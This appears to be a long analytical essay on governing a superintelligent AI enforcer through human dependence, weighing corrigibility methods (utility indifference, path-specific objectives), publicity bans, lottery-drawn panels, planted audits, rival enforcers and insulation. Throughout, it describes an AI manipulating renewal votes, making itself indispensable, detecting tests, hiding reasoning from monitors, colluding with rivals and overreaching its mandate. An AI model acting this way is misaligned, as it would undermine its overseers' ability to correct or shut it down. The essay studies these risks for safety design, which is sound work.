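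A successor also makes it easier for the holders to refuse renewal. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) observe that an AI could obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They therefore require the AI to obey, to make sure that its overseer asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and to be "cautious", meaning that people can always shut it down without ending up below a neutral level of welfare. They prove that an AI meeting all three requirements does people no harm on balance. It can still manipulate them in other ways, for instance by curing cancer while talking them into giving it more computing power.

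A successor lowers F only if the enforcer values its mandate more than its own survival and thinks well of the successor. A copy of itself would satisfy the enforcer completely but would probably share its faults, so the holders would gain nothing by switching. Founders need a successor with the same mandate but a different construction, and they have to pay to keep it ready. They could test it by giving it control of one region for a month each year. If the enforcer found fault with every candidate or handed over incomplete records, that would show it still had a strong interest in staying.

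### Training an enforcer to ignore the vote

Engineers might instead train the enforcer so that renewal does not affect its calculations. Stuart Armstrong proposed the best-known method, utility indifference, in 2010, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined it for an AI with a shutdown button. The AI pursues a normal goal, U_N, until somebody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, afterwards. If shutdown earns it too little, it has reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown earns it too much, it has reason to make them press it. Indifference adds a compensation f to the shutdown reward:

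f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where both expectations depend on what the AI has done so far. The AI now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay anything to change the odds. An enforcer that expected 10 units from renewal and 2 from a lapse would receive 8 in compensation for a lapse.

Soares and colleagues showed that making an AI indifferent to shutdown fails in two ways. One is that an indifferent AI will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that machines it builds obey the shutdown command. An enforcer trained this way might leave drones patrolling after its mandate had expired, because programming them to stop would have taken an extra hour.

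The other failure is that an indifferent AI can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose that the AI gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It then builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the average given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the total after a press to 10 as well. An indifferent enforcer might likewise arrange to lose its mandate after any bad year, perhaps by leaving a scandal for the holders to find. But an AI is not always wrong to cause its own dismissal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an AI never cause a shutdown request, because people may want it to encourage one when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

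Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate other versions with a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door, and it later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It therefore gives everybody a wristband, which earns it about 0.99 units per guest, compared with 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. One remedy is to reward it for serving drinks to guests who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's age. Founders could similarly train an enforcer on the votes that holders would have cast after reading only an independent auditor's report. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method is unsuitable when people want the real event to control the agent. The real vote could still end the enforcer's mandate, but the enforcer would have no reason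 to care about the result.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these ideas in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to damage on purpose, and they suggest people's political beliefs as an example. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, designers replace the delicate part's actual state with an estimate of what that state would have been if the agent had taken some default action.

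For an enforcer, the default might be filing a standard report. Training would count the outbreaks the enforcer prevented, but would calculate the chance of renewal as if the holders had the beliefs that the standard report would have produced. If a speech raised the real chance of renewal from 80 to 90 per cent, the calculated chance would stay at 80, so the enforcer would gain nothing from the speech.

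In the first of two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 unit and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent trained with the new method takes the long way, but if the person happens to fall in, it takes the short way. An enforcer with the same training would not start a panic about viruses, but it might exploit one that began for other reasons.

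The second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully harming the accuracy of the recommendations. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only for things that are "stable", meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. Holders' beliefs may not be stable in this sense. If holders learn nearly everything about dangerous laboratories from the enforcer, a routine bulletin could frighten them as much as a deliberate campaign would.

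Designers would also need a correct causal diagram, a way to observe beliefs, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. When effects unfold over several steps, designers can't get that estimate from experiments alone and have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. A related method, causal indifference, makes an agent prepare for both continuing and stopping while ignoring its influence on which happens. Carey and Everitt report that this removes the problem of machines that won't stop but gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. An enforcer could prepare a perfect handover and never mention the mistakes that would have led the holders to ask for one.

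All these methods also weaken the deterrent that dependence was supposed to provide. If an enforcer does not care whether its mandate continues, its loss from withdrawal, L, is zero. The threat of withdrawal then cannot deter it, although the holders can still disable it. Losing the deterrent may be acceptable if training has also given the enforcer a real commitment to its mandate. But if training failed to instill that commitment, it may well have failed to make the enforcer indifferent to losing its mandate too.

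*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses some of the older failures by giving an AI a way to refuse changes to its goals without penalty. The method rewards each action according to what it would have achieved if the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Because the AI can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to spend effort on preventing a change, and the bonus leads it to accept. The method worked in a simple simulated world where an AI could press a button to block shutdown requests. A version that used only written instructions also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that might shut them down.

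Hudson notes that the method does not discourage an AI from preventing a change if it gives up nothing by doing so. A superintelligence might give up almost nothing by using persuasion. The founders would also have to give the enforcer a real power to refuse its own dismissal, and trust it not to use that power. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, an agent that maximises a single reward cannot meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for safe shutdown.

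Engineers could also work directly on the enforcer's reports. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, locate the parts of a language model's internal activity that control its answer, its confidence and its caveats. They then keep all three as they would be without pressure from the user, while still letting new evidence change them. A similar method might keep an enforcer's report as it would be if no vote were coming.

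To check whether such training had worked, inspectors could give copies of the enforcer identical evidence but different renewal dates. If copies with nearer dates wrote more alarming reports, the training would have failed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a similar technique, replaying recorded tasks and inserting shutdown requests at different points. The tests should resemble a real renewal, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that a test built on one task in one setting cannot show how much a model manipulates in other tasks or settings. A superintelligence might still recognise that it was being tested.

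### Limits on publicity

Founders can lower d by denying the enforcer any direct channel to the public. It could instead send its findings to a small publishing office, which would release them in a fixed format with the evidence attached. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so limits on form may help as much as limits on content. However, people would learn less and learn it later, and the publishing office would become an obvious target for capture. Founders would also have to exempt emergency warnings. If those warnings became more frequent before each vote, the enforcer would probably be using the exemption to campaign.

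Since the 1950s, the US Congress has regularly forbidden federal agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies the ban to partisan material, self-promotion and messages that hide the agency's role. According to Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, GAO has advised agencies that similar restrictions have no minimum amount, so a single dollar or a "like" on social media counts. An agency that breaks the ban also breaks the Antideficiency Act by spending money Congress did not grant. A separate law limits lobbying. According to PEER, which campaigns for public employees, Congress wants to stop agencies from publishing material designed to make the public pressure legislators.

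GAO has caught several agencies using propaganda. In September 2005 it found that the Department of Education had paid a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its policies, and that the department's ready-made video about free tutoring was also propaganda. The department disagreed, but GAO rejected its defence the following July (Davis, 2006, *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts*). In 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had arranged for supporters to post an identical message about clean water. The message reached about 1.8 million people, who could not tell that the agency had written it.

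The rules have worked less well when agencies were willing to ignore them. During the government shutdown of October 2025, automatic replies from Education Department staff blamed one party for the lapse in funding. Common Cause (2025), another advocacy group, asked GAO to investigate. In November a federal judge ruled that the department had violated its employees' freedom of speech by putting partisan words in their replies, but the ruling rested on the First Amendment, not the publicity ban. GAO can announce that an agency broke the law, but it cannot prosecute anyone, and PEER thinks the Justice Department is highly unlikely to do so. The official record of violations also depends on agencies' candour, because GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) bases its summaries on unaudited information from the agencies.

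The bans have therefore exposed some campaigns after they took place. They may have discouraged others, but nobody can count those. An enforcer's founders should copy the rule against even the smallest sums, since a superintelligence could write a million letters for very little money. They would also need a penalty that takes effect before the vote, such as an automatic postponement during which the enforcer has reduced powers, because a penalty imposed a year later would come after the enforcer had been renewed.

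American law leaves another large gap because it lets officials make their case directly to legislators, as the intelligence chiefs did over Section 702. The law is also hard to apply to the most senior officials. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) published a letter asking GAO to consider whether White House appeals to the public about a voting bill had broken the lobbying law. A sponsor who leads a government can make such appeals in his own name, and a ban on the enforcer's publicity would not cover them.

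### Panels drawn by lot

An enforcer can study fifteen permanent delegates for years, but it has much less chance to study people who learn only a week before a decision that they will make it. Athenian courts faced a similar problem with bribery. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, names the general Anytus as the first person to bribe a jury, in about 409 BC. By the mid-fourth century BC, Athenians drew lots on the morning of a trial to decide which jurors would sit in which court, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe.

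In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg (2022) supports drawing lots but doubts that involving more people more directly is enough to stop powerful groups from getting their way. Bagg objects to giving randomly chosen citizens open-ended legislative work, as most proposals do, and would have them oversee officials instead. Renewal suits this approach because the panel answers a narrow question about a record. Its members also serve only once, so a sponsor cannot offer to help them keep their seats.

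Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows that such a panel can handle a bitter dispute. In 2017 its 99 randomly chosen members recommended that the country end its near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban. But early in 2018 the organisers discovered that a recruiter had recruited seven replacement members through acquaintances. Whoever runs the lottery can corrupt it, so founders would need a draw that outsiders could check.

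Relying on volunteers also distorts a panel. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations in 2019 and chose 110 people from the roughly 1,750 who accepted, to match the population. They could match age and education, but people who accept such an invitation may differ from their neighbours in ways that organisers do not measure. If an enforcer had enthusiastic supporters, they might accept more often than its critics. Compulsory service, as on a criminal jury, would reduce this problem but burden the people who served.

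Drawing a panel by lot does not stop an enforcer from persuading the whole population beforehand, which can greatly improve its chance of renewal. Suppose that a panel of 100 people votes as its members would have before the hearing, and renewal needs 51 votes. If 45 per cent of the public supports the enforcer, it wins about 13 per cent of the time. If a campaign raises support to 55 per cent, it wins about 82 per cent of the time. A panel drawn by lot therefore also needs limits on publicity.

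The panel would also know little at first, so whoever briefs it would have great influence. Founders could pay for two panels in the same week, with different staff preparing the evidence for each. If the two often reached opposite decisions, or if both nearly always agreed with whoever spoke last, the result would depend on the presentation.

### Independent scores

Raising b requires showing holders good work that they would otherwise miss. An auditor could plant mock weapons laboratories and count how many the enforcer finds. If it finds 36 out of 40, its true success rate is probably between 77 and 96 per cent. The auditor could also add harmless laboratories that look suspicious and measure how often the enforcer closes them. If these scores influenced the vote enough to raise b from 0.2 to 0.35 while d stayed at 0.3, no value of F would make it worthwhile for the enforcer to give up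 work in order to persuade holders.

Tests of this kind can expose weaknesses. In 2015 journalists reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But the subject of a test may learn to recognise it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. A superintelligent enforcer that watches the whole world would probably notice auditors building a mock laboratory. The founders could forbid it to watch the auditors, but a terrorist might then pose as an auditor.

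People judged by a measure are also tempted to improve the number instead of fixing the problem. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales had failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, partly because of pressure to meet targets. An enforcer might reclassify outbreaks as accidents or delay closing a laboratory until the next reporting period. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job, because it draws effort away from the rest. An enforcer whose renewal depended on finding laboratories might neglect the rights of the people who worked in them.

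It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. The experiment instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

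An enforcer's founders could copy all three changes. The main drawback would be that a second group of experts would have access to dangerous secrets. There would be reason to suspect gaming if results clustered just above the pass mark, or if the enforcer did better on planted tests than on real cases discovered by chance.

### Rivals, reserves and reduced service

In the earlier example, the holders tolerated an overreach that lost them 15 units because they would have lost 100 without enforcement. If a rival enforcer could take over and they would lose only 10 by switching, they would do better to switch. A rival of comparable intelligence can also examine the first enforcer's claims, which might reduce d more than any number of human critics could.

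A loyal enforcer loses little when a good rival replaces it, but a selfish one loses as much as before. Enforcers may even learn from competition to flatter the holders, as El and Zou's models learned from it to spread disinformation in simulated elections. Rivals can also want the same thing. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and each has long reviewed the other's work. Yet in 1978 the directors of both laboratories urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have limited their laboratories' work. Similarly, two AI enforcers might correct each other's mistakes about particular laboratories and still agree to exaggerate the danger of viruses.

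The drawback of this design is that it adds a second superintelligence that could itself go wrong, when the first may have a duty to suppress rivals. The founders would have to stop either from overpowering the other, perhaps by giving each control of different regions. To check for collusion, auditors could show one of them evidence of a planted mistake by the other. If it did not report the mistake, the holders would have lost most of the benefit of having two.

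With a single enforcer, a cap on its reserves makes a refusal to fund it take effect sooner. An enforcer that runs a deficit of 40 units a month without its grant can last six months on reserves of 240 units but only two months on 80. With the lower cap, though, an accidental three-month delay in the budget would also stop its work. People who must spend money or lose it also tend to spend it badly. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) that American agencies spent about five times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week, and that the computing projects they bought that week were of lower quality. An enforcer could also evade the cap by paying suppliers in advance or stockpiling chips, so auditors would have to count prepayments and stockpiles as reserves.

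Staggered terms slow capture through appointments. Suppose fifteen holders serve six-year terms, with five seats changing every two years. A sponsor who wins control of appointments can fill five seats at once but must wait two more years for a majority. Voters who want to remove a bad enforcer must also wait. Staggering does not protect holders from persuasion or dismissal during their terms. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their staggered terms had ended. Early departures, especially among the enforcer's critics, would suggest that the terms no longer protect holders.

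A reduced service during a lapse can make the holders' threat to refuse credible even without a rival enforcer. Founders should limit this service to the duties that give the public the most protection and the enforcer the least power. Suppose that watching for viruses and warning hospitals provides 90 per cent of the protection, and that the enforcer loses 20 units when its other powers stop, compared with 40 in a complete stop. The holders then lose 10 units by refusing, less than the 15 they lose from overreach. The enforcer gains 10 units from overreach, so a chance of refusal above 10/20, or 0.5, deters it. If the reduced service provided only half the protection, the holders would lose 50 units by refusing and would put up with the overreach. The design is failing if the enforcer does much the same work during a lapse as before it, or if it starts to describe closures and seizures as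 part of its monitoring.

### Three holders

Founders can also divide the supply among several holders. Suppose that a budget committee, a body of operators and a renewal panel can each stop the enforcer. To overreach without being stopped, the enforcer has to capture all three. If it captures each with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it captures all three with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the same swing of opinion would let it capture all three together, the probability is 30 per cent, the same as with a single holder.

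Extra holders also make mistakes. If each wrongly withholds its supply in 5 per cent of years, enforcement stops in 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent, of years, which is about one year in seven. The founders could instead let enforcement continue with the support of any two holders, or any one:

| Holders needed for enforcement to continue | Chance of enough captured holders, if independent | Chance if one swing captures all three | Years with a wrongful stop |
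|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 30% | 14% |
| Any two | 22% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 66% | 30% | About 0.01% |

Requiring two holders instead of all three almost eliminates wrongful stops, but makes capture eight times as likely if the holders are independent. If they always act together, requiring all three adds wrongful stops without reducing capture.

Real holders will fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose that one time in ten a single influence decides all three, and otherwise they are independent. The chance of capturing all three is then

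0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.054,

or twice the figure for independent holders. Adding a fourth holder reduces it only to 3.7 per cent and raises the share of years with a wrongful stop to 19 per cent. No number of extra holders can bring the chance of capture below 3 per cent, because the common influence captures them all. Founders would do better to make three holders more independent than to appoint a fourth.

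Designers could give the three groups that the enforcer depends on different sources of information, so that they are harder to capture together. The committee might rely on the auditor's accounts, the operators on what they see in laboratories, and the panel on a hearing with the enforcer's critics. Appointing each group by a different method would also help. If the three began to give the same reasons in the same words, or always changed their minds in the same month, they would probably be responding to the same influence.

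An aggressor who wants enforcement to stop has a much easier task, because it needs to capture only one of the three holders. If it has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each, it succeeds 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Founders can reduce both this danger and the harm from honest mistakes by letting a refusal trigger the reduced service for thirty days, followed by a full stop only if the holder confirms it. If the second decision corrected four fifths of the mistakes, each holder would wrongly stop enforcement in 1 per cent of years, and at least one of the three would do so in about 3 per cent. The enforcer would also have thirty days to change the holder's mind, so the rules would have to keep it away from the holder until the decision was made.

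### When a person does the capturing

A human sponsor can defeat several of these designs without the enforcer's help. A successor that carries on the same mandate gives a loyal enforcer less reason to want renewal, but a president who controls the present enforcer still loses a great deal if he cannot control the next one. Path-specific training removes the enforcer's motive to persuade the holders, but the enforcer may still write propaganda if its sponsor orders it to. Its mandate would have to forbid this, and its makers would have to ensure that it refused.

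A sponsor can also offer jobs and dismiss people, which an enforcer may be unable to do. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who audit American government departments from inside. An enforcer's auditor would be equally exposed if one government could remove it or stop its pay. A treaty could require each holder and the auditor to have a different source of funding and appointments, and could bar holders from working for any member government for several years after they leave. India's experience with jobs for retired judges suggests that the employment ban is worth having, though it would probably discourage some of the best candidates.

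An enforcer captured by a sponsor would probably overlook more violations by that sponsor. To test for this, the auditor could plant forty mock laboratories in the sponsor's country and forty similar ones elsewhere. If the enforcer found 36 of those abroad but only 20 in the sponsor's country, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The sponsor's government would have to let foreign auditors build fake weapons laboratories on its territory, and a government that had captured the enforcer would have strong reason to refuse. The founders should make the tests a condition of the mandate, so that any country that blocks them triggers the reduced service.

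## Whether the check is worth its cost

An enforcer that depends on human cooperation can lapse, and it has a reason to try to influence the opinions of the people it needs. Its founders could avoid most of these problems by insulating it from politics. They would give it permanent funding, its own machines and a mandate with no end date, and let people change its rules only through a demanding procedure. They could also rely on treaties, human inspectors and better defences such as vaccines instead of building an AI enforcer.

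Power could shift even without an enforcer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task about as well as people can. If that AI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might gain such a lead that it became the world's government in practice, with no treaty to restrain it. The risk depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how well the project can do without outside suppliers. Forethought holds these views weakly, but they suggest that doing without an enforcer is safest if progress is slow enough for other countries to keep up.

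### The case for insulation

Many countries let a central bank set interest rates without asking elected politicians, for a reason that also applies to enforcement. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and firms and workers agree wages on that basis. The government can then create a brief boom by letting prices rise faster than it promised. Firms and workers learn to expect this and agree higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which arises even if the government wants only what is good for its citizens, because breaking the promise looks better at the time than keeping it.

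An enforcer's holders would face a similar temptation. They may sincerely promise to stop every invasion, but want an exception when a friendly country invades an unpopular one. If an aggressor gains 10 units from a successful invasion and loses 20 from one that the enforcer stops, it will invade when it thinks the chance of enforcement is below one in three. An insulated enforcer that always acts would deter it, but a dependent one would do so only while the holders seem likely enough to cooperate, and the aggressor can wait until they are quarrelling.

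There is some evidence that insulating central banks from political control works. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and more than 7 per cent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed the head of the central bank in March 2021, two days after it raised interest rates. The bank cut rates sharply that autumn, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, though expensive energy imports contributed.

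The comparison between countries does not prove that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation could produce both stable prices and an independent bank. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) also found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of bank governors predicted inflation better. An enforcer's founders might likewise find that a treaty guaranteeing its independence did little to stop a determined government from interfering.

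Central banks are also much less insulated than the night watchman would be. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that they publish their minutes, testify to legislators and can have their leaders replaced through the appointments process. Legislators with economists on their staff can tell whether a bank has met its inflation target. When several independent banks underestimated inflation in 2021, anyone could see the mistake in other agencies' monthly price figures, whereas an enforcer would gather most of the evidence about its mistakes itself.

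British law offers a model for a compromise. Since 1998 the Treasury has had the power to give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. Such an order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and after three months even if Parliament does. Founders could similarly let enforcement continue by default and put an end date on any order suspending it. A mistaken suspension would then expire on its own. But the enforcer would no longer need the holders' cooperation to operate. They could only switch it off, so it would keep running if they deadlocked.

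The argument for insulation is stronger for an enforcer than for a central bank because a country can recover from a year of bad monetary policy, but nobody can recall a released virus. Suppose somebody tries to release one about once a year, and only the enforcer prevents it. A one-month gap in enforcement at a random time then carries about an 8 per cent chance of a release. An attacker who knows the renewal date can prepare for the gap and make a release far more likely.

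### An error that nobody can correct

An insulated enforcer's mistakes might last almost for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that once AGI exists, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. It would store the goal digitally in many places. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, and the institution follows the majority, the chance that damage changes the goal is about one in 100,000. The institution could also keep its AI systems from drifting as they learn by starting an unused copy of the original system for each important decision.

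Governments have usually changed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values or their own soldiers abandoned them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. An insulated night watchman would prevent invasions, never grow old, suppress rivals and need no soldiers, so most of the causes that have ended bad governments would not end it.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, given enough investment and a solution to alignment, and say little about how likely it is. They are most confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to give up growth and new technology would meet few surprises. But the methods that preserve a good goal would preserve a slightly wrong one just as well. If the founders defined "dangerous virus" so broadly that it ruled out a useful kind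 of medicine, the five copies would all agree on the bad definition.

The argument also counts against dependence, because extinction is permanent too. If a lapse in enforcement let someone release a sufficiently deadly virus, no later vote could repair the damage.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could combine stability with correction by resisting every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. Founders could protect an enforcer's end date this way, for instance by having unused copies of the original system check whether the holders had voted to renew. This would stop the enforcer from ignoring the vote, but it could still influence the voters.

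An institution could also become stable gradually, first planning for a few decades and later for centuries. Founders who are unsure therefore have a reason to start with an enforcer that depends on human cooperation, because they can insulate it later but may be unable to undo that.

Forethought recommends something similar for the project that builds AGI. The project would run under explicitly interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years, because people could design better rules after more thought and with AI's help. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. Its members adopted interim rules in 1964 and hoped to replace them by 1970, but the permanent rules took effect only in 1973. The interim rules stayed in force until then, so the delay did not interrupt the service. An enforcer on the same terms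 would also keep running during a delay, but any government that liked the interim rules could try to keep them by dragging out the talks.

### If an enforcer could persuade anyone

One objection to dependence is that it would be useless against a superintelligence that could talk anyone into anything. Such an enforcer would win every renewal and persuade every operator to keep working. The founders would have funded panels and auditors and accepted occasional lapses for a check that gave them only false confidence.

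This is a good argument against relying on the check but a weak one for insulation, because an enforcer that could persuade anyone could also persuade people to amend an insulated mandate or leave an off switch alone. Insulation would help somewhat by removing one of its reasons to do so, but people would still depend on its restraint. If the objection is right, it is a reason to build no enforcer, or one with much more limited abilities.

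Nobody knows whether such persuasion is possible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI models' effect on opinion had faded some months later. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, but it would have trouble persuading a holder who never spoke to it and had promised in advance to refuse renewal if an auditor reported a particular breach. It might then try to persuade the auditor instead.

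Rost's related worry does not require the enforcer to manipulate anyone. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as verifying a treaty. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes it at least tries to do its job, so the example is close to a dependent enforcer under favourable conditions.

Rost finds four lasting problems with an AI enforcer. People could not follow the reasons for its decisions, its job would tend to grow, a single failure could be catastrophic, and it would always have an uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives. Better institutions might limit its job or provide a backup. But Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to reasons people cannot follow or to uncontrolled power, because it has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

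Rost's most important argument for dependence is that the checks on a superintelligence would all weaken together if people couldn't evaluate its work for themselves. People would need that ability to understand its explanations, judge its answers and decide on a penalty. By contrast, when a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question it effectively and replace its head.

Shared misunderstanding is a serious problem for an enforcer with three holders. If none of them understood what the enforcer was doing, all three could make the same mistake, even if they had separate sources of information, every holder was honest, and the enforcer told them no lies.

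Renewal votes might even help the enforcer's role grow. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful system more duties, each time by a proper vote, and to approve afterwards whatever it did beyond its mandate in a crisis. Each renewal would give them a convenient occasion to do both.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition, since Rost calls a difference in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the usual checks. It is unclear whether an enforcer's advantage would be that large in the matters its holders have to judge. They could see what was in a hidden laboratory without understanding how the enforcer found it, and anyone can tell when a mandate has expired. Rost similarly suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the results. Results are easier to assess for stopping invasions than for preventing pandemics, because satellites show troops massing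 at a border, whereas few people can tell how close a laboratory came to disaster.

### Human sponsors and early years

Requiring human cooperation might restrain a person who directs the AI enforcer, even if it could not restrain a superintelligence acting for itself. People who cannot follow the enforcer's reasoning can still recognise that a president wants his opponents arrested, and some would-be dictators have failed because soldiers would not cooperate. This protection would be weaker if the enforcer would also campaign on the president's orders.

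Dependence may also be useful while the enforcer is still limited. An early version would probably need human technicians, chip factories and evidence from inspectors. The holders could use those years to look for faults, and could insist on approving each upgrade, though rivals might then improve faster than the enforcer. This period might also be short. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within a few months, an annual vote might be held only once before votes stopped making any difference.

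### An enforcer that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a different restraint in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles to serve the people who direct them, but only within the law. They call agents that break the law whenever it helps their bosses "AI henchmen". Before a government could use an agent, it would have to pass tests showing that it follows the law.

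An AI henchman has been compared to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. The threat of withdrawing human cooperation deters an enforcer that calculates this way only if the probability of withdrawal, multiplied by the loss it would cause the enforcer, exceeds the gain from breaking its mandate. A law-following enforcer would keep to its mandate even if there were no chance of withdrawal, because it would treat the rule as binding whether or not anyone could punish it.

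They imagine an AI that runs a prison and forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine. The missed doses permanently damage his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, but the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on its false note, and the state may be immune, so he may have nobody to sue. Penalties after the event would likewise do little to restrain an AI enforcer, so its good conduct would have to come from its design or from people's power to stop it.

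Law-following would be a poor substitute for dependence at present. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that it is enough by itself, and they acknowledge that AI agents may break the law even when their makers intend otherwise, because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adds that a superintelligence might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people could not detect, and might recognise when somebody was testing it. It could also do harm without breaking any law, because legislators wrote existing laws for people, and billions of rapid decisions might each be legal but destructive in combination.

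An enforcer that obeys the law also gains from influencing the law. Kolt warns that AI systems will increasingly help to write and interpret the rules that apply to them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent follow its best prediction of how a court would rule, ignoring any chance to bribe judges, frighten them or hide evidence. They would also send disputes to judges chosen at random from around the country, so no single judge could redirect every law-following agent. But an enforcer could still try to persuade judges with lawful arguments, and it might argue better than any opponent.

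It is also unclear whose law a worldwide enforcer should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the law as a guide for AI because, in a republic, elected legislators make it and independent courts interpret it. The world has no legislature, so the enforcer's founding treaty would have to serve as the law, with a court to interpret it. Citizens of a dictatorship that signed the treaty would have had no say in it.

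An AI enforcer is safer if it both follows the law and depends on human cooperation. A law-following enforcer would stop when its mandate expired. If its training to follow the law had failed, its suppliers and operators could still refuse to help. Chips that run only agents certified as law-following, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would combine the two safeguards.

If ordinary AI systems followed the law, an enforcer might also be less necessary. They would refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, so there would be fewer attempts, and human police might be able to handle those. But a group could build or steal a system without this restraint, and a hostile government could write laws that allowed the weapon.

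Imperfect enforcement may also be worth keeping. Kolt fears that AI could detect and punish even the smallest offences, which would leave no room for civil disobedience and might penalise people before they could challenge an unjust law in court. A short mandate reduces this danger, and human operators reduce it further because they can decline to enforce a rule that has come to seem indefensible.

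### A break-even

Let q be the chance that a fault or a sponsor misdirects the enforcer in a given year, s the share of such cases that the check stops, and H the harm from a case that it does not stop. Dependence is worth its cost if

q × s × H > cost of lapses + harm of opinion shaping.

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. With q = 0.1, s = 0.5 and H = 100, the check prevents 5 units of harm a year. Three holders who can each stop the enforcer will wrongly stop it in about 14 per cent of years. If each wrongful stop does 10 units of harm, that averages 1.4 units a year, and opinion shaping adds 2 more, for a total of 3.4. The check is worth having on these figures, but it would not be if it stopped only one case in five, because it would then prevent only 2 units of harm a year. It breaks even when s = 3.4 ÷ 10, or 0.34.

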